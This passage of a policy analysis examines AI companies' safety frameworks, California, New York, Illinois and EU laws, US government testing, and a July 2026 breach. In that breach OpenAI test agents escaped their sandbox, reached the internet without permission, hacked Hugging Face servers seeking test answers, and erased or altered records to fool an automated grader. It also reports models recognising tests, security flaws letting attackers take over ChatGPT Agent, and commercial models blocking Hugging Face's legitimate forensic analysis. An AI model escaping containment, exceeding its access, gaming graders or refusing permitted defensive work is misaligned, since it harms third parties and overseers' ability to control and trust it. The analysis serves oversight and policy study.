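The order of the companies is more convincing than their letter grades, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the study by Wang and colleagues, which used a different method. But both rankings favor companies that publish a lot, so a careful, secretive company could do badly in both.

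Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, rated twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, in what Zhu calls the most thorough assessment to date. They noted that if a company revises its framework without listing the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has adapted its promises to new knowledge or merely weakened them. A rating made at a single point in time cannot solve this problem.

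### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure that problem by collecting every public version he could find of the twelve frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, moved to another document, or disappeared. He then compared the changes with each company's description of its revisions.

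Companies described eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 significant changes. By a strict standard, 64% of these changes were "silent", meaning that a reader of the company's description would not learn both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which only required the description to mention the general type of commitment, 30% were silent. Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. By the strict standard, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

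| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, test version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No description published |

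Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. If the 173 new commitments are included and each counts as a strengthening, the share falls to just under half of all changes. Both figures give every change equal weight, although a promise to stop developing a dangerous model matters far more than most other commitments.

The exact percentages call for some caution because no second person judged the changes independently. Zhu coded them with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and other runs and versions of Claude did the repeat checks. The checks agreed well on whether commitments had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Zhu also stresses that silence does not prove an intention to hide anything. The people who write a summary may just focus on what they think is important.

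Companies can easily show what they revised by publishing a marked-up copy with every change. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. No other company in the study publishes marked-up copies.

### What the companies loosened, and why

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of "if-then" promises. If a model reached a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic would have a matching safeguard in place or pause. In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic dropped the promise to pause development when it could not meet its own safety requirements. It also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

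Gallagher relays two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make one-sided commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that crossing a threshold would have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown, which put Anthropic under great pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed it. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

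Karnofsky's argument is serious, because a company that would be ruined by keeping a promise has a reason to misread its own tests. But Anthropic could have removed that temptation without dropping the promise, by keeping the threshold and letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed it. The researchers in Gujarat did something similar when they left the pollution limits alone and changed who chose and paid the auditors.

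Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the new version it kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and it did not include this among the twelve changes it listed.

Whether a company has kept a safety promise can depend on how the promise is worded, as in a February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently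 for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the text was clear. No independent body had the authority to settle the question before the model went on sale.

Google DeepMind has added coverage of manipulation and of models it uses internally, and in its latest revision it strengthened more commitments than it weakened. But it also loosened its threshold for models that speed up AI research, although Google described its thresholds as "sharpened" when announcing the changes. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration, while the new text refers only to "historical rates".

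Google has also promised new safety evaluations whenever an update makes a model materially better. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public had used that model for a week before Google published an evaluation of it.

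In August 2025 xAI set an unusually clear limit: it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that lied 72% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, the breach was easier to see than it would have been under a vaguer framework, but there was no one to enforce the limit. xAI has not publicly described any of its later revisions to the framework, so its reasons for them are unknown.

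### Promises that depend on rivals

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The theory of racing predicts this. A company that stops alone may not make anyone safer if a less careful rival takes its place.

A conditional promise could still be useful if every developer made the same one and could check whether the others were keeping it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow down or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. But the proposals require several companies and countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under terms that each could verify. The companies did not say what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. Until somebody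 organises such an agreement, each company can wait for the others to stop without breaking its promise.

AI companies have sometimes slowed down when no law required it. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards, so that they could improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). These decisions are evidence that a company can put safety ahead of speed, though outsiders have had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

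### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine more than its public documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend.

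METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its training of models to behave well. Their main reason for agreeing therefore becomes weaker as the models become more capable.

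The reviewers could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

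METR had more access for a second review, of the danger that AI could automate AI research and make it advance too fast to control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). METR had been harsher about the same topic in the February report, judging in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

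These disagreements are some of the best evidence that voluntary scrutiny can be more than publicity. Anthropic gave METR confidential material and allowed it to publish criticism. In October 2026, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it kept no veto over what they publish about the risks. Akinai (2026) reported the arrangement for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

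Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic could end its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

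More independence would not solve every problem. Cotra argues that the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is at a very early stage. Companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove or disprove, and a model that does well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to pass that test. METR's staff, for example, could say that an argument was weak, but they had no settled method for measuring the risk themselves.

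### Practices that later became law

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law made them do so. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since made this a legal duty for many of the largest developers. Legislators could see from real examples what a framework might contain, and companies could hardly call frameworks unworkable when they already had them. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments were a fast and flexible way to try out policies before writing them into law.

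Risk reports with outside reviews also began voluntarily. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might sabotage its work, with reviews by its own staff and by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the effort as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later adopt, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

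Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty can also make companies promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's more detailed promises therefore remained voluntary, and within a few months it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic did promise to list its changes to the compliance framework, which the law does not require. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the list against them.

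If a company can be fined for breaking its safety promises, it has a good reason to make them vague. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its own compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

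## How AI safety laws and government testing work in practice

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks, but it lets them decide most of what goes into those frameworks. The European Union went further and gave officials the power to examine a model themselves or take it off the market. The US government has a small testing centre with no legal power to stop a release. Congress is considering three bills that would create such a power.

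### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. A training run of that size costs very roughly $100 million on rented chips, so few companies qualify. Each must publish a short report whenever it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and governs the models it uses internally. The company must review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days.

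The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition probably excludes the risk of a model helping criminals rob a million people one at a time.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has been harmed. The theft of model weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out deception.

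California's definition therefore excludes many near misses, though aviation has learned a lot from them. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents reported to it.

SB 53 may uncover more through employees. It forbids companies to retaliate against staff who report safety risks or violations, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Whistleblowers who win in court can recover their legal fees.

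The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with the heavier duties. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million about every 90 seconds. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $6 million by skipping the safety test even when no sales were at stake, so with a 30% chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed $20 million to deter it. Large developers probably have more to fear from the publicity, or from a lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence.

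The law's defenders consider fines secondary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some means of checking the companies' claims. The evidence this produces should then help legislators write better laws. The report adds that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more complete information about serious incidents.

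### The first complaint

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first public test of SB 53. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own promise by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said it was "confident in [its] compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

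OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because indirect tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. It also said that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release rather than alongside it.

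The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its refusal to say matters because only the attorney general can seek the fines. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's documents and publish an accusation, but it could not sue the company under SB 53. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to be able to sue when a regulator failed to act.

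The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Under SB 53, a company can choose its own safety plan and change it later, as long as it follows the current version and describes it honestly. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one sentence of its plan before it released the model, which would not have made anyone safer. Still, the law gave outsiders a specific legal question to ask, and OpenAI had to answer it in public.

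### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law more closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office dedicated to overseeing developers, while California relies on an emergency agency and a general law-enforcement office.

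Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. New York's legislators had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Much of the technology industry fought the Illinois bill too, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

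| State | When the law applies | Yearly independent audit | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | No | Compulsory frameworks and incident reports |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | No | A dedicated oversight office |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes | Outside checks on compliance |

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own framework. If the framework is vague, an honest auditor may have to pass a company whose precautions are poor. Developers will also hire their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. But Illinois could adopt that trial's remedies without rewriting the framework rules.

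The first compulsory audits under Illinois's law are due 18 months after the governor's signature, based on the dates in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then, the companies that signed the White House accord should have had outside auditors for a year, if they keep their commitments.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document how they built a model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it safely, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks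 they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it after taking comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. A provider can sign the code or show another way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

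That chapter requires companies to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies still decide how much of each risk to accept, but they must justify the limit to the European Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, let independent evaluators examine the model. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, and unlike in California, they must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

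For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The maximum fine for a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion, roughly 10,000 times the maximum California can seek for one violation.

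By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The Commission's evaluation unit started with 36 people, so the Commission will depend heavily on information from companies and outside scientists.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital rules, moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, so the EU can scrutinise a powerful model for catastrophic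 risks before the rules on discrimination apply to a hiring tool built on it.

### China

China controls AI services before they reach the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Under a technical standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, because the rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", though others cover discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. This binding pre-market approval shows that a government can impose checks on a fast-moving industry without stopping it. But the tests have mostly covered what chatbots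 tell the public, rather than whether a model could escape control or help an expert build a weapon. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Even a strict approval system can lack legitimacy, and Chinese citizens have little say in what the tests should forbid.

### The American testing centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center tests AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them.

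Those tests have found problems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre has also published comparisons of American and Chinese models. One found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

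The centre has no statutory power to stop a release, and an executive order in June 2026 kept federal reviews of models voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies may feel less free in practice, however. Hashim and colleagues write that compulsory approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the government already influences when models come out, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

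The centre is also a weak institution. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

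Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months before that, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre.

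Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. While the centre publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether its findings have been changed, so resuming publication would be an easy first step towards restoring its independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced similar pressure from the White House, but it can still refuse a licence.

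### Three bills in Congress

All three bills before Congress would replace this arrangement with a regulator with legal power. They differ most in how the government would learn that a model is dangerous.

| Bill | Who tests | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
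| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could go on release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model, and could order an emergency halt |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating a company's internal work. Hashim and colleagues explain that its evaluators would test a model before the developer's staff could use it and again before its release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties.

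If the president signed the act in March 2027, its 18-month delay would mean the government did not have to begin routine testing until September 2028. The delay would not apply to emergency halts. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could be delayed for a different reason, because both rely on private verifiers that hardly exist yet. ARI warned in July that the market for them would take years to set up.

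That warning was about an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden some state laws as soon as it passed. In June its sponsors had proposed a three-year ban on such laws, but the July version had no end date, so states might have lost their rules years before the federal system was ready. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the bill, pointed out that states would have kept most of their authority over how people use AI. By November the sponsor had revised the bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the new version sets a federal minimum, and the other two bills also let states be stricter.

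A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws could leave people less protected than they would be with no federal law.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with a single Republican sponsor. President Trump could veto any of them.

### Slow laws and fast models

Critics often complain that legislation arrives too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In the United States, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

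But legislatures can sometimes act quickly. Congress took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages into the first FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. This was possible partly because the main companies already had frameworks to publish. A law can start almost at once if it requires every company to do what careful ones already do, but it takes longer if it needs new inspectors, standards and laboratories.

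Legislators can also reduce the need for amendments by letting officials set and revise the technical standards, as the SAFE AI Act would. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Giving officials more discretion makes the rules quicker to update, but companies then need to lobby fewer people to influence them.

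### Who has the skill to test

A law that requires government testing depends on capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that CAISSI would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before a testing requirement had much force.

The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would come to $500,000 per model, leaving nothing for research, standards or offices. A developer can easily spend more than that on its own tests. Congress could quickly provide more money, since even $200 million a year would be small by federal standards. Hiring enough staff would be harder because AI companies can pay far more.

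The institute suggests that, with so few developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This is a good argument for starting with a public body. Hundreds of drug companies or thousands of factories might justify a market of private inspectors, but five AI developers could easily become every inspection firm's only important customers.

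People with the right skills also move between government and AI companies. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge and may be the only way to staff a regulator. But they also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might later hire them, so a testing agency needs rules about when its staff may join a company they have examined.

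### Small firms and a patchwork of rules

Frontier AI laws put few burdens on small firms. SB 53 does not cover a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, and a small company that trains a frontier model does not have to write a framework. The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have fully exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less.

The thresholds may exempt too much. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid California's heaviest duties. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, dangerous abilities may also appear in models below the computing threshold. Basing the duties on tests of what a model can do would be fairer than basing them on revenue or computing power, but someone would first have to test many more models.

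Large companies object more to rules that differ from state to state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that differing state laws are costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace them. State legislatures have considered nearly 1,200 AI bills and passed about 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

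However, most of those laws don't address catastrophic risk. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are so alike that the centre thinks their drafters coordinated them. A developer can write one framework for all three states and add an audit for Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also focus on published frameworks. The patchwork may grow if California adopts the proposals it announced in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

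### Models that never go on sale

Most of these laws start to apply when a company releases a model. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, perhaps to help train its successor.

SB 53 partly covers this period. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks. The office cannot order the developer to stop using the model. The EU AI Act's duties mainly apply once a company places a model on the European market, though the code of practice also asks signatories to assess risks during development. In their September letter, ARI and its allies asked Congress to require examination before internal as well as external use, which the SAFE AI Act would do.

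Testing before internal use would be expensive and intrusive. Developers produce many experimental versions of a model, and bringing in officials for each one would make no sense. A regulator could instead require a check when a model first passes some level of ability, or before the company lets it act without supervision. The regulator would then have to rely on the company to report honestly when a model reached that point, unless it had its own staff inside the company.

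### What a pass means

Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but cannot prove it safe, because testers can always miss something. The *International AI Safety Report* also warned in 2026 that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts.

Imperfect tests can still be worth having. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of those 10 and never fails a safe model. The regulator blocks 8 models and lets 92 through, including 2 dangerous ones. The chance that a model on sale is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. If the test caught only 5 of the 10, the chance would be about 5%.

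A test could do harm if it led developers to drop strict safeguards they would otherwise have kept. The 2 or 5 dangerous models that passed might then cause more damage than all 10 would have caused with those safeguards. A regulator should therefore treat a pass as permission to release a model with its safeguards in place, and keep the power to withdraw that permission. The European Commission can already recall a model. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state take the model off the market.

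## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of all three approaches

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The breach injured nobody, and the known financial damage is small.

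### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report, which relies on the company's own records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents (models acting on their own) leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's security responders |
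| 5 July | After a crash, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and fix some flaws, and testing resumes on 7 July | The responders, but their leaders do not grasp that the agents are communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, but OpenAI does not |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system has attacked it | The public, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whose models did it |
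| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data | OpenAI still does not suspect its own models |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to stop the test and contact Hugging Face | Both companies realise they may be investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public learns about the June decision to continue |

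On 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's own tool detected later activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI restricted the test models' internet access, monitored its network and kept security staff on call. It also had an internal safety group and a board committee to oversee its precautions. The June alarm worked, and the responders traced it to the right test two weeks before the break-in, but they then let the test run.

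Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives with a broader concern, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

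OpenAI concedes in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. If the New York Times is right, two people saw a weakness before the breach, though their emails do not prove that anyone foresaw an attack on another company. Yang (2026), summarising the investigation for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports OpenAI's response that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

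OpenAI has since tightened internet access and expanded a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This reverses the presumption of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule resembles the September accord's commitment to give oversight staff enough power to intervene.

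OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, so the monitoring might do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI also shut down the research model that had done most of the hacking and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

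OpenAI and its critics disagree about how unusual the failure was. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between them. It also points out that it was measuring the models' full abilities, so it had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. But in its own review, OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to break into surrounding systems had become more common during training, partly because training had rewarded them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee quoted by Yang, blames poor security and careless training, and thinks other AI companies are not much better.

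When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it looked like hacking. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face instead used a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

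On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Since nobody had been hurt, the law could have required a report only under its exception for models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, but doubted that the breach showed the required increase in the risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke the deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill.

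The case for deception became stronger after they wrote. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader would not notice their cheating. But it found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers, and a lawyer could argue that misleading a grading program is not the same as deceiving the company. The increase in risk also remains doubtful, so the state's decision is defensible.

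The law would not have produced faster disclosure even if it had covered the breach, because OpenAI told the public one day after making the connection, well within the law's 15-day limit. A duty to report the earlier signs would have mattered more. Under the same limit, a report on the May sighting would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in, but a report on the June alarm would not have been due until 12 July, when the break-in was already under way. The state would also have needed staff who understood the warning and some power to act on it.

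OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The public cannot check whether OpenAI also sent California a report that the law did not require, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the text published by CounselStack. Arnold and Llerena say such a report would have to include little more than a date and a short summary. They recommend requiring companies to report a loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and giving officials the power to demand details.

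### Prosecutors and a lawsuit

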